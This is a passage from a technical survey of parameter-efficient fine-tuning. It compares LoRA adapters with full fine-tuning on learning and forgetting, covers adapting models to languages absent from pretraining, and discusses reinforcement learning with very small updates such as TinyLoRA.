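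Suppose the model learned 0.1 bits of generalizable information from each token of the code instructions, or 7.3 million bits in all. The 0.1 is a guess, since nobody has measured this quantity in these runs. That would be 0.18 bits per adapter parameter at rank 16, 0.046 at rank 64 and 0.011 at rank 256. By those thresholds, the smaller adapters would fall behind full fine-tuning if the training was eliciting a skill, but none would if it was teaching one. The example shows that an adapter can fall short even on a skill the model already has.

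### How many directions a full update uses

Biderman and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in far more directions than a typical adapter can. To count them, they used the singular value decomposition, which splits the change Δ in a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece acts like a rank-1 adapter, with v as its input direction and u as its output direction. The number σ, called a singular value, sets its strength. The team ordered the pieces from strongest to weakest and found the smallest number k that accounts for 90% of the total squared strength:

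σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.9 × (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If a matrix is made up of four pieces with strengths 10, 3, 1 and 1, the squared strengths add up to 111, and the strongest piece accounts for 100 of that. The measured rank is 1, although the matrix has rank 4. If all four pieces were equally strong, the measured rank would be 4.

After continued pretraining on code, approximating the change in one query matrix required a rank of more than 1,500 out of a possible 4,096. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the required rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. It rose with further training and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices. This is evidence against the idea, which helped motivate LoRA, that fine-tuning naturally makes low-rank changes.

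The high rank of the weight change from full fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the task itself needs a high rank. Biderman and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning may reach a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, and that reproducing a weight change may take more directions than performing the task. They measured the rank of the change only for continued pretraining. They also found that adding a small amount of random noise to a matrix produces a similar spread of singular values.

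*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured rank by counting the singular values larger than 1% of the largest. By that count, a supervised fine-tuning update had 97% of the maximum rank, while the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which contains no learning, had 99.6%. A small useful change mixed with many weak random ones could therefore look almost full rank. In editing experiments on synthetic data, *Behemoth* (2026) likewise found that the measured rank of a full update was not a helpful guide to the LoRA rank required.

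Rank is also a poor measure of how much information a change contains. Multiplying a weight matrix W by 1.01 changes it by 0.01W, which has the same rank as W, but a single number specifies the change. The method in *HyperAdapt* (2025) produces high-rank updates to an n × m matrix by training only n + m numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers, the same as for a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A high-rank update may therefore elicit a skill the model already has, and a rank-1 update can store a new fact.

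### What the models forgot

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. The table gives the average score for the same models as before. Higher scores mean less forgetting, and random guessing would give about 33%.

| Method | Code, pretraining | Code, instructions | Mathematics, pretraining | Mathematics, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
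| LoRA, rank 16 | 63.5% | 65.2% | 63.7% | 61.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 62.6% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 60.8% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 61.7% | 63.1% | 61.6% | 59.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 54.5% | 51.2% | 61.8% | 59.0% |

Training on code lowered scores the most, and full fine-tuning lowered them much more than LoRA did. After 16 passes through the code instructions, the fully fine-tuned model had dropped to 41.4%, while the LoRA model at rank 256 scored 51.7%.

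A model that learns less usually forgets less, so forgetting should be compared between models that learned equally well. On code instructions, the rank-256 adapter still scored 63.1% on the other tests when it reached its peak of 49.8% on HumanEval. When full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on HumanEval, its score on those other tests had fallen to 44.6%. Weight decay and attention dropout, two common ways of restraining full fine-tuning, protected the model from forgetting much less well than the adapter did.

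In continued pretraining on mathematics, the model learned much more with full fine-tuning than with the rank-256 adapter, and forgot no more. The amount a model forgets is therefore a poor measure of how much new skill it has gained. Web pages on mathematics contain a lot of ordinary English, which may have helped preserve the model's other abilities.

### New directions in adapted weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting in the weights, partly by analyzing Biderman and colleagues' own models. They applied the singular value decomposition to whole weight matrices before and after training, rather than to the change alone. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest directions closely matched one from the base model. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of them. They call these "intruder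 dimensions" and define one as a direction y in the tuned matrix for which

max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

Here the xᵢ are the directions of the pretrained matrix, and ε is a chosen similarity threshold. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and resembled full fine-tuning.

To test whether these directions cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else unchanged. In the rank-256 model trained on mathematics instructions, cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on text like the pretraining data. Accuracy on the task fell by only 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that, at least at high rank, intruder dimensions cause forgetting that isn't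 necessary for learning the task. In the rank-16 model, the same intervention removed 46.5% of the forgetting but also reduced accuracy by 15%, so there the intruder dimensions held part of what the model had learned.

An intruder dimension does not necessarily show that tuning taught the model something new, even though it looks like added structure. The team shows that adding a strong random vector to a weight matrix also creates an intruder dimension. In a square matrix of full rank, the pretrained directions already span the whole space, so an intruder is a new mixture of old directions. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, to each.

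LoRA does not always forget less than full fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the much smaller RoBERTa-Base, LoRA forgot less even where both methods had learned the task equally well, but at high learning rates it forgot more. It also forgot earlier tasks faster when they trained one model on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the lowest-rank adapters did worst.

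### Variants of the adapter

If the form of the adapter caused the gap, a better form might close it. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants. PiSSA starts the adapter at the largest singular components of the pretrained matrix instead of at zero, and DoRA trains the size of each row of weights separately from its direction.

Many of the gains reported for LoRA variants seem to come from the choice of learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues compared nine variants with plain LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. When they tuned the rate for each method, the best scores were all within one or two points of each other. PiSSA worked best at about a tenth of LoRA's best rate, so a comparison at one shared rate can favor either method.

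They trace the difference to the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error changes as the weights move. Training can take only small steps where the curvature is high, and PiSSA starts at a point with roughly ten times LoRA's curvature. A very low learning rate can therefore make a variant look better than it is. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA on GSM8K by 64.1% to 52.8% at such a rate, but with good rates plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants tested.

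Fine-tuning methods with similar scores can differ in how much of the model's earlier ability they preserve. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares six methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 20,000 training examples each of mathematics and code. Li, Lu and Liu tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated every run three times. The table shows the results for three of the methods when Llama was trained on code. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests, and the last column gives the increase in loss on encyclopedia text, in nats per token.

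| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA, and scored higher on one test and slightly lower on the other. Plain LoRA caused the least forgetting on code with both models and in four of six comparisons on mathematics. The study shows that the choice of adapter affects forgetting, but it did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not show whether any variant closes the gap in continued pretraining.

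Li and colleagues also restored the strongest pretrained directions in models trained on mathematics. For every method, this reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker directions did. With plain LoRA, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by about one point and Llama's by 27. Evidently, the gain from the same method and training data can depend heavily on the strongest directions in one model and hardly at all in another. Neither result shows how deep fine-tuned behavior goes in general.

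### Whether learning less means only eliciting

The fact that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning doesn't show that they only elicit latent skills, and the clearest evidence comes from training on mathematics instructions. From a base score of 14.5%, the rank-256 adapter reached 63.4% at its best and full fine-tuning reached 64.2%, so the adapter achieved 98% of the gain from the same data. If full fine-tuning taught the model to solve these problems, the adapter almost certainly taught it most of the same skill. It is also plausible that both methods elicited much of this gain, since the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built needed only a few thousand bits to get a high GSM8K score from a stronger base model.

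A larger gap between the two methods could more easily reflect a difference in kind. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning kept improving as the data grew, while the rank-16 adapter barely improved. We would expect this if the adapter brought out existing skills and full fine-tuning added new ones. But the rank-256 adapter did improve, at roughly a fifth of the speed of full fine-tuning on code, and we would see the same pattern if adapters learned the same things more slowly.

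Repeated sampling gives a hint about code instructions. Biderman and colleagues drew 256 programs per problem from the base model and from models tuned for four passes, then estimated the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one. If c of n samples are correct, this is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. A model with four correct programs among 256 has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

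Full fine-tuning led clearly at k = 1, with the adapters following in order of rank, and the gaps narrowed once k passed 16. According to the paper's main text, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at 64 samples, but the appendix shows full fine-tuning ahead throughout. Either way, part of the adapters' deficit came from producing correct programs less often rather than from being unable to produce them. All the tuned models did substantially better than the base model, either because training taught them something or because it made very rare successes more common.

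The changes in the weights do not support the inference either. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts directions already present in the pretrained weights, while LoRA adds strong new ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that LoRA teaches new skills and full fine-tuning elicits latent ones, the opposite of what the scores seem to suggest. A better test, which none of these comparisons ran, would use both methods to train base models with different pretraining on the same task, and compare how much information each method needed.

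An adapter's score is also an unreliable upper limit on a model's latent skills. A tester trying to bring out Llama 2's programming ability with a rank-16 adapter and four passes through the code instructions would have measured 35.8%, while rank 256 or full fine-tuning on the same data reached nearly 50%.

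## Languages and tasks absent from pretraining

A base model cannot have a fully latent ability to translate a language it has never seen. Adding a new language is therefore a better test of whether tuning teaches new skills than code or mathematics, which every large model has already seen. With a small adapter, a model can learn enough of an unfamiliar language to label text in it and sometimes to translate it. The adapter mostly supplies words and spelling, while the frozen weights supply much of the grammar and the ability to do the task. Adapters work poorly when the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, cannot represent the language's script.

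### How to tell whether a language is absent

Corpora labeled as English contain a lot of text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier on six of these corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. Because the classifier made mistakes, they also read 200 flagged lines from each corpus. Most were real foreign text, and some paired foreign words with their English translations.

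Small amounts of other languages in the pretraining data seem to matter. They made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data, and no single one made up more than 0.15%. Yet the more text RoBERTa had seen in a language, the better it identified parts of speech in that language, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. Retraining the model on purely English text would test this, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can filter a large corpus that thoroughly. The problem grows with scale, since even 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

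A corpus can also lack a language but contain most of its structure through related languages. Sardinian text is rare on the web, but Sardinian shares much of its grammar and many word roots with Italian and Spanish, so a model already trained on those languages has less to learn.

Researchers have three main ways to check whether a language was absent from pretraining. They can search the corpus if it is open, although an exact search finds copies and misses related languages. They can compare how well the model predicts a text and its English translation, which works for closed corpora but measures the model's ability in the language rather than its exposure to it. Or they can invent a language, which rules out earlier exposure, though the language may still resemble something in the pretraining data.

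### How language adapters work

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, trained separate adapters for languages and for tasks. Their main base model was XLM-R Base, a Facebook model with 270 million parameters, pretrained on 100 languages. The adapters are small inserted modules like those of Houlsby and colleagues, and the base model stays frozen throughout. To recognize names in Quechua without any labeled Quechua examples, for instance, the method works as follows:

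1. Train one language adapter on English Wikipedia and another on Quechua Wikipedia. In both cases, the training task is to fill in hidden words.
2. Put the English adapter in the model, freeze it, and train a task adapter on top of it with English sentences in which the names are labeled.
3. Replace the English language adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

A further module adjusts the token embeddings. It splits each embedding into two halves, e₁ and e₂, and computes

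o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂)

o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁)

where F and G are small trained networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers e₁ and e₂ exactly. This matters because XLM-R uses one embedding table both to read tokens and to predict them, so a reversible module can adjust both ends of the model with the same parameters. All the adapters together add 8.25 million parameters, or 3% of the model.

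Pfeiffer and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 languages, eight of which XLM-R had not been pretrained on. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. The last column covers pairings whose labeled examples came from one of the eight unseen languages.

| What was trained | All pairs | Labeled examples in an unseen language |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, on the task | 32.6 | 26.2 |
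| All weights, on target-language text and then the task | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Task adapter only | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Task and language adapters | 37.6 | 29.4 |
| Task, language and embedding adapters | 38.2 | 29.5 |

A task adapter alone did worse than full fine-tuning, especially with unseen languages. Adding language adapters more than made up the difference, and the complete set also beat full fine-tuning on text in the target language. The swap in step 3 is unusually direct evidence of reuse. The task adapter never trained on Quechua and the Quechua adapter never trained on labeled names, so the ability to recognize names must have carried over from English.

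But recognizing names requires little understanding. In a harder test, the model had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. The full system scored 53.7% in Haitian Creole, another unseen language, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why frozen embeddings can fail for a new script

An adapter can use only the information that the tokenizer and embedding table preserve. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) replaces any word it cannot build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. If two Amharic words both become that token, they enter the network as the same vector. Parameters trained above the embeddings can then distinguish the words only by context, and the model cannot write either one.

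*UNKs Everywhere* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) trained a separate tokenizer for each language and counted the tokens that mBERT could not represent. The share was 86% for Amharic, 85% for Divehi and 66% for Tibetan, but only 1 to 3% for unseen languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Māori and Guarani.

To fix this, they gave each language its own 10,000-token vocabulary and trained new embeddings for it together with the language adapter, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They again tested name recognition, with labeled examples from four widely used languages.

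| What was adapted | Nine unseen languages in known scripts | Five unseen languages in new scripts |
|---|---|---|
| No language adaptation | 35.1 | 6.6 |
| Language adapters, old embeddings | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Language adapters, new embeddings from random values | 39.0 | 48.1 |
| Language adapters, new embeddings partly copied from the old ones | 51.0 | 52.5 |

Replacing the embeddings more than doubled the score for new scripts. Starting from random values lowered the score by 13 points for known scripts, because this discarded what the old embeddings had stored. Copying the embeddings of tokens that appear in both vocabularies recovered nearly all of that loss.

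Name recognition overstates these gains. The longest shared tokens are often names in Latin letters, such as "Massachusetts", which a model can spot without knowing the surrounding language. Results were less encouraging on a test of Amharic sentence structure, where the best methods linked about 35% of words to the word they depend on, up from 10%, but no more than 13% of words also had the right grammatical label.

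Most recent tokenizers avoid unknown tokens by splitting unfamiliar characters into bytes. This preserves the information, but the model then has to build words from only 256 possible pieces. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 20 poorly covered languages. It used IA3, an adapter that only rescales the model's activations, because IA3 had done better than LoRA in preliminary trials. The task was to sort sentences into seven topics, and always choosing the most common topic would score 25%.

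After this training, accuracy averaged more than 60% for languages in common scripts. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Santali, an Indian language with its own script, stayed slightly below 25%. DeepSeek's tokenizer produces 0.99 tokens per byte of Santali, so almost every token is a single byte. The tokenizer splits Tigrinya almost as finely, but accuracy on Tigrinya rose above 45%. The model was already better at predicting Tigrinya before the training, so both earlier exposure and the tokenizer appear to matter.

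A prompt did better than the adapter in some of these cases. One Santali sentence with its English translation raised Llama 3.2's accuracy by 36 points. But the sentence was chosen for its similarity to the one being classified, so the model may have taken the topic from the English. Randomly chosen examples often lowered accuracy. Engineers who have enough text usually add tokens for the new script and then continue pretraining, as *SinLlama* (2025) describes for Sinhala.

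### Adding languages to BLOOM

BLOOM is an open model whose pretraining deliberately covered 46 natural languages. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) added eight more, including Russian, Thai, Korean and Guarani, to versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They compared continued pretraining of all the weights against training language adapters like those in MAD-X. They used 100,000 text samples for most languages and 30,000 sentences for Guarani. They kept BLOOM's tokenizer because it works with bytes.

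They then prompted the models to do tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, without training them on those tasks. Continued pretraining worked best on the smallest model, but adapters did better on models with 3 billion parameters or more, even though continued pretraining gave lower perplexity on Russian text. (Perplexity is the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower means better prediction.)

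A test of the models' internal representations suggests why. Yong and colleagues checked whether a Russian sentence's vector in the adapted model was closest to the vector of its English translation in the original model. With adapters, larger models matched sentences more accurately. With continued pretraining, the smallest model did best and the larger ones did much worse. They hypothesize that a large model has enough capacity to process Russian separately from English, and may then lose access to skills it learned in other languages. A frozen model with an adapter has to keep using its original representations. The hypothesis fits both results.

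Yong and colleagues estimate that adapters still need about 100 million tokens to adapt a model effectively. With less data, an adapted 3-billion-parameter model did worse on some tasks than the unadapted one. Performance on Guarani improved only in the larger models. Unlike in the Santali results, the script made little difference, perhaps because the models had far more text to learn from about how bytes form words.

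### Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

More recent studies use LoRA instead of inserted modules. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) trained SmolLM2, a small English model with public training data, on five passes through 95 million tokens of Faroese, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA gave lower perplexity. It also scored roughly 2 to 4 points higher on three sets of sentence pairs in which the model had to prefer the correct sentence to a corrupted one. The 360-million-parameter version scored between 94% and 98% on these sets with LoRA.

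Training first on another Scandinavian language usually helped. Icelandic, the closest relative in vocabulary and word forms, gave the best results on grammar, which suggests that the model reused structure from related languages. Gains in comprehension were inconsistent, whichever language came first.

In *LLiMba*, Ballore (2026) adapted the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to Sardinian in two stages. The first was continued pretraining of all the weights on 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian and 2.4 million of related languages. The second was instruction tuning on about 14,400 examples, with either full fine-tuning or an adapter. The table gives BLEU scores for translation.

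| Training | English to Sardinian | Sardinian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| First stage only | 17.3 | 33.5 |
| Both stages, full fine-tuning | 21.0 | 38.1 |
| Both stages, LoRA, rank 64 | 23.6 | 39.6 |
| Both stages, LoRA variant, rank 128 | 25.3 | 40.7 |
| Both stages, LoRA variant, rank 256 | 28.5 | 41.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used no adapter, so the table does not show that LoRA could have taught Sardinian from the beginning. It also does not show that LoRA is better than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning ended with a training loss of 1.19, compared with 0.87 for the rank-256 adapter. Since full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can, it probably needed longer training or a higher learning rate. The effect of rank is also uncertain, because the settings that scale the adapter's output changed along with rank.

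In some tests, LoRA nearly matches full fine-tuning. On African languages with little training data, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports that Llama 3 scored 28.93 with full fine-tuning and 28.48 with LoRA on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words.

High ranks are not always necessary. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with variants that divide the adapter into several parts and choose among them for each input. With Llama 3.1 8B on ten languages, rank 2 gave the best overall results of the six ranks tested, from 2 to 64. The study used one learning rate throughout and didn't compare the adapters with full fine-tuning. It therefore shows that a small adapter can be competitive with a larger one, but not that either learned everything it could have from the text.

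### Reading a language and writing it

A model can often read an unfamiliar language before it can write it. The original Qwen model scored 11.7 when translating from Sardinian but only 2.8 when translating into it. A reader can guess what a Sardinian word means if it resembles Italian, but writing the word requires knowing its exact form.

Ballore, a native speaker, put the same 11 prompts to each version of the model. After the second stage, every version wrote fluent Sardinian, but the content was not always accurate. Asked about the footballer Gigi Riva, the rank-256 model gave a correct biography, while the rank-64 model invented a World Cup victory in Scotland. The rank-128 model translated better than the rank-64 one but made worse factual errors and sometimes broke into Chinese. Even the rank-256 model made up Sardinian-looking words, such as "cungafròngias", when asked to describe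 the island's culture. The fully fine-tuned model stayed closest to real vocabulary. These were single runs on few prompts, but they show problems that translation scores miss.

A model can get better at predicting a language while getting worse at comprehending it. When Srivastava and colleagues extended training to as many as 200 languages, the adapters reliably improved prediction of translated text, especially for languages with little data, but consistently lowered reading comprehension scores. In the Faroese study, the small adapted models beat the much larger multilingual model Apertus-8B at recognizing correct sentences, but Apertus scored slightly higher on comprehension. Small models can evidently learn the form of a language quite well without gaining a large model's ability to use the content of a text.

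Low perplexity is especially misleading for scripts that the tokenizer splits into bytes. Each Tibetan character takes three bytes, the first of which is always the same and so adds almost nothing to the loss. Ballore cites a Tibetan version of the same Qwen model that reached a perplexity of 1.54, or about 0.6 bits per token, but scored only 0.26 BLEU when translating from Chinese. Comparisons of bits per token, including those based on excess description length, should therefore not mix languages that the tokenizer handles so differently.

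### Invented languages

Constructed languages allow a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains sentences in 21 constructed languages with English translations. Some, such as Interlingua, borrow their words from natural languages, and an English speaker can understand much of the Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere". Others, such as Klingon, have invented vocabularies.

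Before any training, open models averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating into English from languages with borrowed words, and 14.5 from languages with made-up words. In the other direction, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. The team searched OLMo 2's open pretraining corpus for word sequences from each language. Greater exposure went with better translation for languages with borrowed words (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions), but there was no clear relationship for those with made-up words. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped most with made-up words, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 for borrowed words.

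Jeong and colleagues then trained a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-9B for each of the eight languages with more than 20,000 sentence pairs. The model learned all eight. With borrowed vocabulary, it started at a fairly high score and improved smoothly. With made-up vocabulary, it barely improved over the first 16,000 training tokens and then improved steeply.

The late rise may partly reflect how the results are plotted rather than a new skill suddenly appearing. Each step along the horizontal axis doubles the amount of training. A model that learned at a constant rate would gain as much between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens as in all earlier training, so its curve would also look flat and then steep. Only two of the eight languages, Klingon and Quenya, have made-up vocabularies. The difference in starting scores is better evidence than the late rise that the model could reuse borrowed words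 and had to learn the others.

Pretraining data also contains some Klingon, since fans have put plenty of it on the web. But the dictionary results suggest that the model knew few Klingon words, which is more relevant than whether the data contained any.

### Ciphers, rare programming languages and made-up rules

Replacing the letters of a real language using a secret code creates text that no corpus contains, but the model may decode it. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) notes that some models can decode simple substitution ciphers, so it uses a more complicated scheme that replaces some letters with pairs of letters.

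*Rashid* (2026) tests whether the model decodes enciphered text before translating it. The researchers enciphered five languages with letter-for-letter substitution and asked the model to name the original language, identify the cipher and recover the text. The model consistently guessed English for four of the languages, none of which was English, but often identified Polish correctly. Its attempts to recover the text scored below 5 BLEU for every language, so whatever it could translate, it was not doing so by decoding the text first.

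Ciphers are also a hard case for any measure of latency, because a task can need very little information in principle and still be difficult to elicit. The key to a substitution cipher on 26 letters contains only about 88 bits of information (log₂ 26!). By that count, an enciphered language is very close to one the model already knows. But enciphering breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so the model would have to apply the key letter by letter or learn many words again.

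Rare programming languages are less certain to be absent from pretraining data. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) uses two, Brainfuck and Befunge, because they seldom appear in that data and look nothing like Python. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), the best prompting result on 80 problems was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge, and no model solved any problem beyond the easiest level. As with the password-locked models, fine-tuning might bring out skills that prompting missed, and newer models may do better.

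These studies of ciphers and programming languages tested prompts rather than adapters, so they show how to check whether a task was absent from pretraining but not what a low-rank adapter can learn. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) proposes LoRA fine-tuning on synthetic examples when prompting falls short for a specialized language that describes chemical reactions. The cleanest evidence still comes from Petrov and colleagues, whose rank-1 adapter taught small digit-string models to count, a skill missing from the models' controlled pretraining.

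An enciphered language would make a good test at larger scale. Researchers could confirm that the base model cannot decode it, then train adapters of several ranks on the enciphered text. The model's score on the original language would serve as a ceiling, much as a locked model's score with the password does.

### What was new and what was reused

The division between new and reused material differs from case to case, and some of the entries below are inferences from which training helped.

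| Case | New to the model | Reused from earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Quechua in XLM-R | Words and word patterns | The alphabet, and name recognition learned from English examples |
| Amharic in mBERT | Script, tokens and embeddings | The frozen layers above the embeddings |
| Russian in BLOOM | Most Russian words and grammar | Reasoning about sentences in other languages |
| Sardinian in Qwen2.5 | Spelling, idiom, some words and local facts | Grammar and word roots shared with related languages |
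| Klingon in Qwen3.5 | Nearly all the vocabulary | English, and the general skill of translating |
| Counting digits in a small model | Matching and counting | The representation of digit strings |

By a rough calculation, a small adapter can hold what a model must learn for a new language. Suppose the language has 10,000 common words of seven letters each. Spelling a word takes at most 7 × log₂ 26, or about 33 bits, and linking it to one of 50,000 meanings the model already has takes about 16 more. The whole vocabulary comes to about 490,000 bits, or about 245,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A rank-2 adapter on every matrix of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 million parameters, which leaves plenty of room for grammar and usage. A small adapter's success with a language therefore doesn't show that the model already knew it.

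The estimate depends on the model already having the 50,000 meanings, and there is some evidence that adapters leave such shared structure in place. *Which LoRA?* (2026) found that instruction tuning in Urdu, Swahili, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu with several kinds of LoRA did not noticeably change how the model represented languages at each layer. Those languages were in the pretraining data, though, so the result may not extend to Klingon or Santali.

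Fine-tuning can teach a model new content, such as a language absent from pretraining, without rebuilding the skills that use it. Removing a Quechua adapter removes the Quechua it learned, but the name-recognition adapter is unchanged and can be used with another language.

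## Reasoning gains from very small updates

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance at mathematics with far smaller updates than supervised training needs, in one case by training only 13 parameters. An update that small cannot hold the methods of school mathematics, so this result is some of the best evidence that tuning elicits skills the model already has. The main evidence that reinforcement learning also teaches new skills comes from experiments that did not limit the size of the update.

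### One bit per attempt

In supervised training, every token of a worked solution gives the model some information. In policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a whole solution, often thousands of tokens long, and receives a single score. Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt supplies only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

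The lab also gives a more formal version. The update from one attempt is a direction that makes the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage A, which is how far the score was above or below average. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so information about which answers are correct can enter only through A:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information that the update G carries about the unknown reward function R, given the training so far. H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. For a right-or-wrong score, H(A) is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and 0 when it never succeeds, in which case it learns nothing. At one success per thousand attempts, 320,000 attempts would supply about 3,650 bits.

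*LoRA Without Regret* reports results that fit the argument. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. On a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3 8B improved at almost the same rate with full fine-tuning and with adapters of every rank tested, and it began to check its work and backtrack under both methods. In supervised training, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full fine-tuning.

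The limit of 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, enough for a sizable computer program, so it doesn't imply that reinforcement learning can only bring out behavior already in the base model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that some people draw that conclusion from such arguments. The same limit applies to full fine-tuning, so the argument explains why a small adapter can keep up with full fine-tuning, but not whether either method teaches a skill.

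### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains two vectors for every matrix it adapts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and describe its two strongest rank-1 components. Each P is a fixed, random 2 × 2 matrix, and only the v's are trained. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so a single trained number can adjust the whole model. TinyLoRA can only recombine directions in which W already acts strongly, whereas ordinary LoRA can add others.

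Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% when only 13 parameters were trained, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to absorb every detail of the text because nothing marks which details matter, whereas a reward marks them and averaging over many attempts cancels out the rest. They add that supervised training might do better on solutions the model wrote itself.

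At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. This is far too little to describe how to solve word problems, and the networks with random weights described earlier solved almost none of these problems even with much longer programs. The frozen weights must therefore have supplied nearly all the skill. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

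Part of the 15-point gain may have come from adapting to the test format. In the team's experiments on MATH, which used a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before tuning, and training 13 parameters raised this to only 91.8%. The gain was larger on harder material. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. The table shows their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on MATH. The "sampled" columns give results when the model chose each token at random according to its probabilities, and the "top choice" columns give results when it always took the most probable token.

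| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, top choice | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 86.9% | 51.0% | 63.9% |
| 16 | 79.7% | 88.7% | 58.3% | 68.6% |

With four parameters trained, sampled accuracy rose by about 8 points on both tests, but top-choice accuracy did not improve. The simplest explanation is that training made the model choose less randomly. It could already solve 88% of the GSM8K problems by taking its top choices, so it needed no new mathematics to reach 73% when sampling. This explanation does not cover a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, which improved on GSM8K both when sampling and when taking its top choices.

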